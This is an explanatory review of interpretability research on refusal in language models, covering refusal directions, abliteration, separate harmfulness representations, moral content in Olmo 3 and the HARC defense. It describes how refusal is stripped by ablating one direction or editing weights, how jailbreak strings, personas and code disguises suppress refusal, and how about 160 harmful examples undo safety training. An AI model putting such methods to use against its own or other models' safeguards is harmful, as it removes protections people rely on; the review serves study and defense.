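# Whether a Language Model's Values Survive the Loss of Refusal, and What Alignment Training Changes in the Weights

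## Refusal, values and knowledge in a trained language model

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Companies turn these models into chatbots through further training, which also teaches them to refuse some requests, such as how to poison a neighbor. Refusal is the most visible result of *alignment training*, the training that makes a model helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm. Developers also want this training to make the model truthful and considerate in the many conversations where nobody asks for anything forbidden.

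Refusal is easy to remove from a chat model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made 13 openly available chat models largely stop refusing with one very small change to each model's internals. Hobbyists now publish "abliterated" models that they have altered in this way. Removing refusal might leave the model's judgment and other behavior unchanged, or it might remove most of what alignment training had achieved.

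### From base model to assistant

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. The result is a *base model*, which has no settled character and continues any text in the same vein, whether it is a sermon or a threat. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of every character in a story. In the paper's example, a woman asks an ex-colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent his ambition, her trust and the conflict between them. A model that predicts human text well therefore learns a good deal about harm, blame and obligation before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

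Next, in *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers take example requests x with good answers y and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. They do this by minimizing −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

In *preference optimization* the data are pairs: for one request, a better answer and a worse one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Developers then adjust the language model to write high-scoring answers, less a penalty that grows as its output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, normally the model as SFT left it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give its objective, which is to minimize the average of

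−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ the worse one and π_ref the reference copy. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model raises the better answer's probability, relative to the reference copy, by more than it raises the worse answer's. The loss therefore puts little pressure on the model to change anything on which the two answers agree. If both answers in every pair expressed the same view of immigration, the formula would not push the model's view either way.

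*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters. It was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code ("midtraining") and 50 billion tokens of long documents. SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning followed, with much of the reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the base stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about 9 days, including repeat runs to find good settings. This difference in time is only weak evidence that alignment training has a superficial effect, since a short stage could still change how a model behaves in every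 situation.

### Weights, activations and directions

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. There are billions of them, arranged in large tables (matrices), and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes with those weights while it processes a text. The model has several dozen layers, which run in sequence. For each token, a layer reads a list of a few thousand activations and adds to those numbers before the next layer reads them. Changing an activation affects only the computation in progress, unlike changing a weight, which affects every later computation that uses it.

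A list of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which some property varies. Researchers often find a direction by the *difference of means*. They run the model on many inputs that have the property and many that lack it, average each group's activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other. When the two groups are harmful and harmless requests, the result is the *refusal direction*.

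Take a toy model whose activations have only three numbers. Suppose harmful requests average (5, 1, 6) and harmless ones (2, 1, 2). The difference is (3, 0, 4). Its length is 5, so the vector of length one that points the same way is r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). *Ablation* deletes from an activation h whatever part of it lies along r:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

The product r·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For h = (4, 7, 2) it is 2.4 + 0 + 1.6 = 4. Ablation therefore gives h′ = (4, 7, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.6, 7, −1.2). This vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.

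Ablation leaves the middle number at 7, so if the toy model kept its estimate of a request's harmfulness there, the estimate would not change. If it kept the estimate in the first number, ablation would cut it from 4 to 1.6, because that number's direction is not perpendicular to r. So whether the loss of refusal damages other information depends partly on the angle between r and the direction that encodes that information. Researchers report the angle as a *cosine*, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. The angle is not the only factor, because later layers compute with the ablated numbers and can turn a change along one direction into changes along several.

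Low cosines also need careful interpretation, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular by default, with a cosine near zero. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the cosine expected by chance at 0.012 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum with a cut-off, that researchers train to tell from a model's activations whether a text has some property. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information in a readable form, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

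### Three meanings of "distributed"

People who disagree about whether alignment is "distributed" through a model are sometimes just using the word differently. A feature of the model may be spread over many individual weights, many layers, or many independent directions, and it can be spread in one of these senses but not another. For example, Arditi and colleagues prove that ablation, which deletes r from the activations, is exactly equivalent to an edit of the weights. This edit alters every matrix that writes into the activations, at every layer, and usually changes most of the numbers in those matrices, but all of the changes act along the single direction r.

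The technical words for a small change have the same ambiguity. A *weight update* is the weights after a stage of training minus the weights before it. An update is *sparse* if most of its entries are zero, and *low-rank* if its outputs are all combinations of a few independent directions. Neither property implies the other. The 4×4 identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so only 4 of its 16 entries are non-zero. But it returns every input unchanged, so its outputs can point anywhere in four dimensions and its rank is 4, the highest possible. A 4×4 matrix filled with ones has no zero entries, but multiplying it by any list of four numbers gives their sum written four times, which is always a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1), so its rank is 1.

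Knowing how many weights alignment training changed is not enough to tell whether someone could undo the training by deleting a few directions.

### Knowledge, judgment and disposition

The claim that "the model's values survive" is too vague to test. It could mean that the model still knows what is harmful and what is right, which can be tested with probes and with questions that have factual answers. This is a modest claim, because a model can know right from wrong without valuing what is right, just as a swindler knows what fraud is.

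The claim that a model's values survive the loss of refusal could mean that the model still calls a thing wrong when someone asks. But a model can judge an act wrong and still do it. Developers train *helpful-only* models to comply with every request so that they can measure dangerous abilities. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) describes two such models, Jinx 32B and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that answered harmful requests and then, when the user asked about it, often expressed regret and disowned the answer.

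Some research on "values" also belongs under judgment. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average probabilities of supporting, staying neutral and opposing across many questions about that topic. A model that scores (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on immigration is mostly neutral. This measures what the model says on contested questions and does not show whether it would help a forger.

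The claim about *disposition* is that a model without refusal otherwise behaves as it did before. A test of this claim has to measure other dispositions, such as honesty, caution and how the model treats a person in distress. It also has to separate inclination from ability, which most benchmarks do not. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), the model plays a research director at an investment fund who must predict each week whether a stock will rise or fall, using a fixed bundle of analysts' briefs and a debate transcript. Every version of the model receives the same material and no request is harmful, so any systematic difference in optimism or confidence comes from the model making the prediction. Such a difference would not necessarily be a moral one, but it would show that removing refusal had changed behavior well beyond refusal.

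Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Even if a probe detects cruelty perfectly in a model's activations, the model may still describe cruelty as admirable. A model that condemns cruelty in conversation may also still assist with it.

### What pretraining already supplied

Suppose a researcher removes refusal from a model and a probe still separates moral from neutral text without error. The base model may already have distinguished the two before alignment training, so the result does not show that alignment training planted the model's moral sense too deeply, or spread it too widely, for a small edit to reach.

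In the cases researchers have checked, the model usually represented moral content before alignment training. Reblitz-Richardson followed Olmo 3 through 25 versions from pretraining to the end of alignment training, and a probe for moral content scored 100 percent on every one. Because the base model already had a perfect score, the probe cannot show what alignment training added. The same study tracked a set of three directions that separate moral from neutral text. Their cosine similarity with their final pretrained form was already 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then turned these existing directions substantially, by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there.

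Factual knowledge shows a similar pattern. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) located where a model stores relevant facts by copying activations, one position at a time, from its processing of a true statement into its processing of a false one. The resulting maps for the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or above on every dataset. The direction that separates true from false statements was also much the same in both versions. When they transplanted activations from the base model into the post-trained one, the knowledge nearly always carried over. Transplants from the post-trained model into the base model often failed, so post-training had added some new representations while the old ones still worked.

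The evidence is mixed on whether refusal is already present before alignment training. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three base models refused an average of 48 percent of 100 harmful requests, while the corresponding chat models refused 90 percent. In two of the three, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the refusal direction also stopped the base model's refusals, which suggests that later training strengthened an existing mechanism. But in other models, Du and colleagues found that refusal directions from base models transferred poorly to their trained versions. In Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of only 0.155 between the base model's harmful-versus-harmless direction and the later refusal direction. That is about twice what matched random directions reach, so the base model had a faint precursor of the refusal direction.

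Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a base model. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain chatbot refusals. LLaMA 1 7B, the third model Kissane and colleagues tested, was trained on text from before ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half the requests, but often bluntly or by pleading incompetence, and ablation did not stop it from refusing. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instruction data in midtraining, as Ettinger and colleagues report. A behavior found in a base model was therefore not necessarily learned from ordinary human writing.

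The remedy is to compare three models rather than two: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after refusal removal. If a trait is missing from the base model but present in the other two, alignment training introduced it and refusal removal did not remove it. This result would not show how widely the trait is spread, because it might lie along another single direction that nobody has yet tried to delete.

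### A thin control or a change of character

The literature offers two competing accounts of alignment training. In the first, the model's understanding comes from pretraining, and alignment training only adds a mechanism that detects certain requests and triggers a refusal, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson argues for a version of this account based on evidence from Olmo 3, but also reports that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B draws on much broader moral content.

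The thin-control picture resembles the older *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training mostly selects a format for answers. Its defenders point out that a thousand examples can turn a base model into a capable assistant, that it can be enough to train a set of parameters less than one percent the size of the model, and that a good prompt sometimes works without any training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) expresses these arguments in terms of a single measure, the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a chosen score on a task. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough. Critics reply that performance on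 many tasks keeps improving with much more training.

These results concern mathematics, translation and instruction following, so they apply to values only by analogy. The analogy is also imperfect, because a short program can have a broad effect. For example, the instruction "answer as a villain would" is only a few dozen bytes long but changes nearly everything a model writes.

On a rival view, alignment training changes the model's character broadly, and refusal is one expression of that character. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way. They cite *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer produces broadly bad behavior. For example,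 models trained to write insecure code later expressed wishes to harm people. Anthropic's guidance for its models rests on a similar view. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that training even a quite narrow behavior "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is".

Both pictures trace moral knowledge to pretraining, so its survival does not favor either. Nor does a low-rank update, because a change along a single "character" direction would have rank one and still affect behavior everywhere. The pictures differ in what they predict about the model's disposition. If alignment training adds only a thin control, an aligned model without refusal should behave much like its base model playing an assistant, and training it to comply with harmful requests should remove refusal and change little else. If alignment training changes the model's character,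 the model should remain distinctly unlike its base model after refusal is gone, and training it to comply should also worsen its other conduct, since willingly helping with a poisoning is evidence of bad character.

The second picture makes no such clear prediction about ablation, because ablation gives the model no new examples to learn from. Marks and colleagues discuss a comparable case in which nonsense strings trick a model into complying. They attribute this to a fault in the program that plays the Assistant rather than a change in the Assistant's character. By the same reasoning, deleting a refusal direction could leave the character intact. Removing refusal by ablation and removing it by training may therefore have different results in the same model.

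## What the refusal direction controls and what it reads

If deleting one direction stops a model from refusing, that direction might represent the harmfulness of a request, or only the signal to decline. Deleting it would therefore either stop the model from representing harmful requests as harmful, or leave that representation intact while the model complies anyway. Researchers have tried to determine which by intervening on activations.

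### Deleting and adding one direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions by the difference of means and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other output least.

Arditi and colleagues first gave each model 100 harmful instructions. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. With the refusal direction removed from their activations, the models refused far fewer, and a separate classifier labeled many of the answers unsafe. In a second experiment, the researchers added the direction to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B refused to give three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information "can be dangerous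 and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" is a little strong for the Llama 2 models. On another set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed complied 80 percent of the time without a system prompt, but only 23 percent of the time with its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 63 and 4 percent. The default system prompt made much less difference to the Qwen models with the direction removed. So the Llama 2 models had some other way to refuse, at least when instructed to be cautious.

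A direction can be strictly necessary and sufficient for refusal without being where the model's values are stored. In a smoke alarm with a single wire from the sensor to the siren, for example, cutting the wire silences the alarm during a fire, and connecting the wire to a battery sets off the siren in clean air. The wire is necessary and sufficient for the noise, but the sensor detects the smoke and still works after the wire is cut.

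The refusal direction could be like the wire or like the sensor's reading. Both hypotheses predict what Arditi and colleagues saw, since deleting an estimate of harm would stop refusals and inflating it would cause them. The way they found the direction doesn't distinguish between the two, because the models refused nearly all the harmful examples and few of the harmless ones, so any average difference between the groups mixes harm with refusal. Gemma's answer about yoga also fits both, since the model may have detected a danger or produced the excuse that usually accompanies a refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it could represent "harm" or "danger". Even an estimate of harm would be only part of what people mean by a model's values, which also include honesty and fairness.

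An experiment by Arditi and colleagues shows that the direction also matters in unaltered models. In Qwen 1.8B, adding a nonsense string of the kind that tricks models into complying with harmful requests lowered the activation along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. They traced the drop to eight attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. These heads normally draw on the words of the request, but with the string present they drew on the string instead. One would expect this if the direction depends on information about harm that the model computes elsewhere, though the analysis covers only one small model and one string.

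### Many directions with one effect

The refusal direction turns out not to be unique. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for directions that make refusal steadily more likely when added and that stop refusals when deleted, while leaving answers to harmless requests alone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone contains every vector of the form

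λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two b's the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. The larger cones worked less reliably, especially in small models, where many of the directions that the researchers sampled from them had little effect.

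Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference of means, and deleting either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter test, under which two directions are *representationally independent* if deleting either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. In each model, several refusal directions came close to passing this test. Deleting several of them together had more effect than deleting one, which suggests that they do not all act through the same mechanism.

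An optimizer might find directions that work when someone manipulates them but that the model never uses. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings of text that suppress one of the independent directions. The strings they found got harmful answers 36 percent of the time, so input text alone can affect that direction. However, every search for directions used the same target answers, which came from the model with its difference-of-means direction deleted or added, so the searches may have favored variations on a known mechanism. Ablating the optimized directions lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 40 percent less than ablating the difference-of-means direction did. Some of the side effects of ablation therefore come from an imprecise choice of direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

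Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request. These included requests for help with crime, requests for professional advice, questions that treat the model as a person, tasks beyond its abilities, incomplete questions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

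Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 requests, half of which called for a refusal, and chose the requests so that the unaltered model handled exactly half of each kind correctly. With any one direction added at full strength, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 percent of those it should answer. Its accuracy therefore stayed near 50 percent, and none of the directions made it better at telling the two kinds apart. Llama 3 8B and an early Qwen 7B model behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen.

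The directions did change the wording of the refusals. The one for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, and the one for incomplete questions produced terse expressions of confusion. To explain what the directions share and how they differ, Joad and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A small core of entries recurred across all the kinds of refusal, while a larger number were specific to particular styles or subjects. On this account, the 11 directions have the same main component and differ in the rest.

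Deleting directions gave less uniform results than adding them. In Gemma, ten of the 11 directions each turned fewer than 5 percent of refusals into answers when deleted, while deleting a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of request turned 81 percent. This may be because deleting a single direction removes only part of the shared ingredient. If the direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that ingredient, √(1 − 0.5²), or 87 percent, of the ingredient's length remains. But adding the same direction can push the model as far toward refusal as the experimenter likes. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful examples from four collections, so their direction was also an average, which may be part of why deleting it worked.

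These findings correct the claim that refusal has a single direction, but they do not make refusal look much more robust. Activations in the Qwen 2.5 models that Wollschläger and colleagues compared have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. A mechanism that occupies only five of them, or that one well-chosen average can mostly disable, is still easy to attack.

### A sense of harm apart from refusal

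To distinguish a model's representation of harm from its signal to refuse, researchers need cases where one occurs without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared the model's activations at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request and, a few tokens later, the end of the fixed template that separates the request from the reply.

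Activations at the last token of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template group by whether the model is about to refuse. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay close to other harmful requests at the first point, but close to answered harmless requests at the second. Refused harmless requests moved from near other harmless requests to near refused harmful ones. The average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first point gives a *harmfulness direction*. According to Zhao and colleagues, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

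Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so this experiment alone cannot show that they mean different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which noticing harm and declining call for different words. After a description of the request, they asked: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

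| Request | Normal answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Only the harmfulness direction changes the answer as a change in perceived harm would. Adding the refusal direction to the question about the bomb turns "Certainly" into "No", although greater perceived harm would have left the answer at "Certainly". The refusal direction apparently pushes the model toward negative words whatever the question is.

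However, that reading of the second row weakens the first row as evidence. "No" is the right answer about the cake, but it is also the kind of word that the refusal direction favors. So although the test separates the two directions well, an unchanged "No" does not prove that adding the refusal direction left the model's judgment of the cake intact. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection, that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, not refused it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" only describes what the direction does, which may be no deeper than producing words of refusal. They expected that if the model could answer freely, some replies would resemble "No" and others would decline to answer.

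Repeating the test on other models gave mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same size.

The internal harm signal also seems harder to change than refusal. Some *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, lowered the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues then trained models to accept harmful instructions, and report that this had "minimal impact" on the harm signal. This is plausible because a model can learn to comply with harmful requests while still distinguishing them from harmless ones. They also report that a classifier using the harm signal recognized 75 percent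 of persuasive jailbreaks aimed at Qwen 2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe requests.

This is evidence about what the model knows rather than how it is disposed to act, though a monitor can use the signal. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies across types of risk, while refusal is more uniform. They suggest this might help explain why training a model to accept one kind of harmful request can weaken its behavior on all kinds, since the training may act on the shared refusal signal.

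### What refusal responds to in Olmo 3

If refusal is a separate signal, it might respond only to a narrow impression of harm, or it might draw on the wider moral understanding that a model uses to judge a broken promise or an act of kindness. Reblitz-Richardson studied this in four open models: Olmo 3 7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The most detailed experiment used Olmo 3.

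Comparing angles would not have been enough to show whether the refusal signal depends on moral information. The signal appears at the end of the template, where the model's activations vary along few dimensions. By a standard estimate, Olmo 3 uses about 15 effective dimensions there and more than 40 at tokens inside a text. In this narrow space, even directions known to be moral overlapped with the rest of the moral subspace less than random directions did, so a small overlap is weak evidence that two directions are unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson did find a cosine of only 0.10 between the refusal direction and a *judgment direction*, which separates approving from disapproving verdicts at the same token, but even perpendicular signals can depend on the same information.

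The experiment instead used *patching*, which replaces some of the activations from one input with those from another. The inputs were closely matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help keeping honest records of it. Reblitz-Richardson ran the model on one request, substituted activations from the other, and measured how far this moved the model along the refusal direction and along the judgment direction.

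A full substitution transfers everything that differs between the two requests, including their wording and topic. To isolate moral content, Reblitz-Richardson took directions that distinguish moral from neutral text and ranked them by how much of the variation between the two they account for. The next patches transferred only the part of the difference that lies along the first k of these directions. If d is the difference between the two sets of activations and P_k d is that part of it, the *transfer* is

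R(k) = (shift caused by patching P_k d) / (shift caused by patching d)

Transfer is the fraction of the full patch's effect on the refusal signal that remains when the patch is confined to the chosen moral directions. In the first run, the full patch moved the signal by 0.083, and a patch confined to three moral directions moved it by 0.028, a transfer of 0.34. Three random directions moved it by less than 0.001, so moral content does influence refusal.

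Reblitz-Richardson then widened the set of moral directions from one to 16:

| Moral directions patched (k) | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions to the patch keeps changing the model's judgment, but the effect on refusal levels off after three. About 76 percent of what changes refusal in these pairs lies outside the 16 moral directions. Patching a single harm direction gave a transfer of 0.33, at least as much as patching all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 "reads" harm, meaning that the refusal signal changes when the model's impression of harm changes, and that refusal makes little use of the rest of the model's moral understanding.

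The experiment shows that much of the information used in judgment does not affect refusal, but it does not identify most of what does. If one harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, roughly two-thirds comes from something else, which could be further information about harm that the direction does not capture, or something as superficial as vocabulary.

The sample was also small. Reblitz-Richardson began with 23 pairs and added 19 more, which were inconclusive alone. On all 42, the 95 percent interval for refusal at k = 16 is 0.13 to 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgment. But both runs used the same set of pairs for judgment, so the second run retested only refusal. Reblitz-Richardson computed an interval for the gap between judgment and refusal only for the three-direction moral subspace. The gap there was 0.21, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. About 140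 pairs would be needed to determine whether the gap is real.

Olmo 3 is also an awkward model for this experiment because it refuses so little. It declined only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests in a graded series, so the experiment measured movement along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals. In another test, Reblitz-Richardson deleted the judgment direction at one layer, and refusals rose from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests. Deleting any of five random directions changed nothing. If refusal did not depend on judgment, deleting the judgment direction should have changed nothing either. The judgment direction may contribute to refusal, or it may just lie near something else that does.

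### Models that differ from Olmo 3

Llama-3.1-8B does not fit the pattern. When Reblitz-Richardson patched moral content into it at a middle layer, the transfer to refusal was 0.85, slightly higher than the 0.79 for judgment. Patching only a single harm direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.59. Llama's refusals therefore appear to depend on broad moral content. To test whether the extra moral directions were just further aspects of harm, Reblitz-Richardson built a richer description of harm with four directions. It covered 21 percent of the moral content behind Llama's refusals, while four directions for positive and negative sentiment covered 24 percent, so harm accounted for that content no better than sentiment did.

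The contrast between the two models is smaller than the main Olmo 3 figures imply, though, because those figures came from a later layer. At the same depth as the Llama measurement, Olmo's transfer was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B doesn't settle whether refusal draws on moral content as broadly as judgment does. Its transfer to refusal was 0.54, against 0.38 for harm alone, so refusal responds to something beyond the single harm direction. But the gap between refusal and judgment was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25 on 19 pairs, which is too wide to answer the question. There was no patching experiment for GPT-OSS-20B. Its refusal direction is more closely aligned with harm than with other moral content, but that is only a correlation. The model's written reasoning also affected its decisions. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted into this reasoning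 an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. Inserting the opposite argument reversed six of ten refusals.

Llama's refusal direction responds to a broader range of content, and its refusals were also harder to ablate. Deleting one direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 57.5 percent to zero in Olmo 3 and from 100 percent to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90 to 47.5 percent in Llama. Llama's moral judgments also became less accurate, which is consistent with its refusals and moral judgments sharing mechanisms. Perhaps refusal is harder to remove when it draws on more of what a model knows. But Llama differs from the other models in many other ways, including its training data and developer, so one case cannot settle this. Reblitz-Richardson proposes training a model so that its refusal signal responds to the same moral content as its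 judgments, but has not tried it.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such an experiment. Its training method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, links refusal to the model's representation of harm, but not to its representation of morality in general.

The method grew out of a study of how jailbreaks work in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide in the middle layers but separate in the later ones, where a prompt can affect one without the other. A jailbreak that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal high. Rephrasing a harmful request did the reverse, and disguising it as computer code suppressed both signals. As the model wrote its answer, the harm signal returned, strongly for the persona and rephrasing attacks and weakly for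 the code attack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it, but too late to change its response.

During training, they measure the cosine between the model's activations and each direction, p_harm and p_ref. For a harmful request, training minimizes

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target of 0.5. Suppose a request gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The first term is zero because the harm signal already exceeds the target, and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. For harmless requests the method penalizes any positive value of either cosine. It applies the same rules to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in order to catch harm that the model recognizes only once it has begun to write. The training also includes ordinary examples of refusals and a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests.

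The formula trains the harm and refusal signals to be high on the same inputs, but it doesn't make refusal depend directly on harm. In the layers that Chua and colleagues trained, the two directions became much more closely aligned.

They then tested the models with four kinds of jailbreak, and another language model scored the responses from 0 (the model declined) to 1 (it fully complied). The average score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 for Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 for Qwen. Scores on general ability hardly changed. On one test with harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell from 11 to 3.5 percent for Llama and from 9 to 2.6 percent for Qwen. Some rival methods resisted jailbreaks better but had drawbacks. DPO, for instance, brought Llama's average down to 0.067, but the model then refused 49 percent of those harmless requests.

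HARC includes ordinary refusal training as well as the link between harm and refusal, so the training alone might have produced the improvement. Chua and colleagues tested this by removing the link. On three of the jailbreaks, Llama then scored 0.233 on average, compared with 0.120 for the full method, and Qwen scored 0.400, compared with 0.173. The link therefore accounts for a good part of the improvement.

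The method strengthens the effect of an existing harm signal, so it helps much less when a request barely produces one. This was the case for requests disguised as code, where Llama's score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290.

HARC also gave little protection against further training. About 160 harmful examples were enough to return Llama to its original behavior, roughly as many as it took to undo ordinary refusal training. *Circuit breakers*, an older defense that alters the model's activations on harmful content more broadly, remained partly effective until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues think HARC has few side effects and is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the activation space.

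Linking refusal to the models' representation of harm thus made them harder to trick but no harder to retrain. We can infer less from the experiment about the proposal to connect refusal with moral understanding more widely, because harm is the one thing that refusal in Olmo 3 already seemed to track. Chua and colleagues also did not test their models against ablation. Because the refusal and harm directions are more closely aligned in these models, deleting the refusal direction might also remove part of the representation of harm.

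## Tests of the same model before and after refusal is removed

Experiments on activations show what a refusal signal depends on, but they give only indirect evidence of what else a model loses when it loses refusal. A more direct method is to give a model the same tests before and after refusal is removed. Both versions have the same pretraining and alignment training, so a systematic difference in their results comes from the removal. Most researchers who have made this comparison removed refusal by ablation, usually by permanently editing the weights ("abliteration").

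### What the model still knows

Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in Olmo 3 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then trained new probes for moral content on the edited models. The probes made no errors, just as on the originals, and moral content still occupied five effective dimensions in each model. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, could not be tested this way because no single direction removed its refusals while keeping its output coherent. One candidate removed 4 percent of them and another removed none. A third removed 88 percent, but only by making the output incoherent.

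This result is unsurprising given the geometry of Olmo 3. Only 0.10 of the refusal direction's length lies within the space spanned by the moral directions, so no moral direction has a cosine above 0.10 with it. Removing the refusal direction therefore leaves every moral direction with at least 99.5 percent of its length (√(1 − 0.10²)). Later layers could still have scrambled the moral information, but the probe results are evidence that they did not.

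The probe result is fairly weak evidence because the task is so easy. Probes for moral content already scored 100 percent on early pretraining versions of Olmo 3, so they might well miss moderate damage. And because Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes on the edited model, they could succeed even if the edit had moved the information to directions that the rest of the model does not use.

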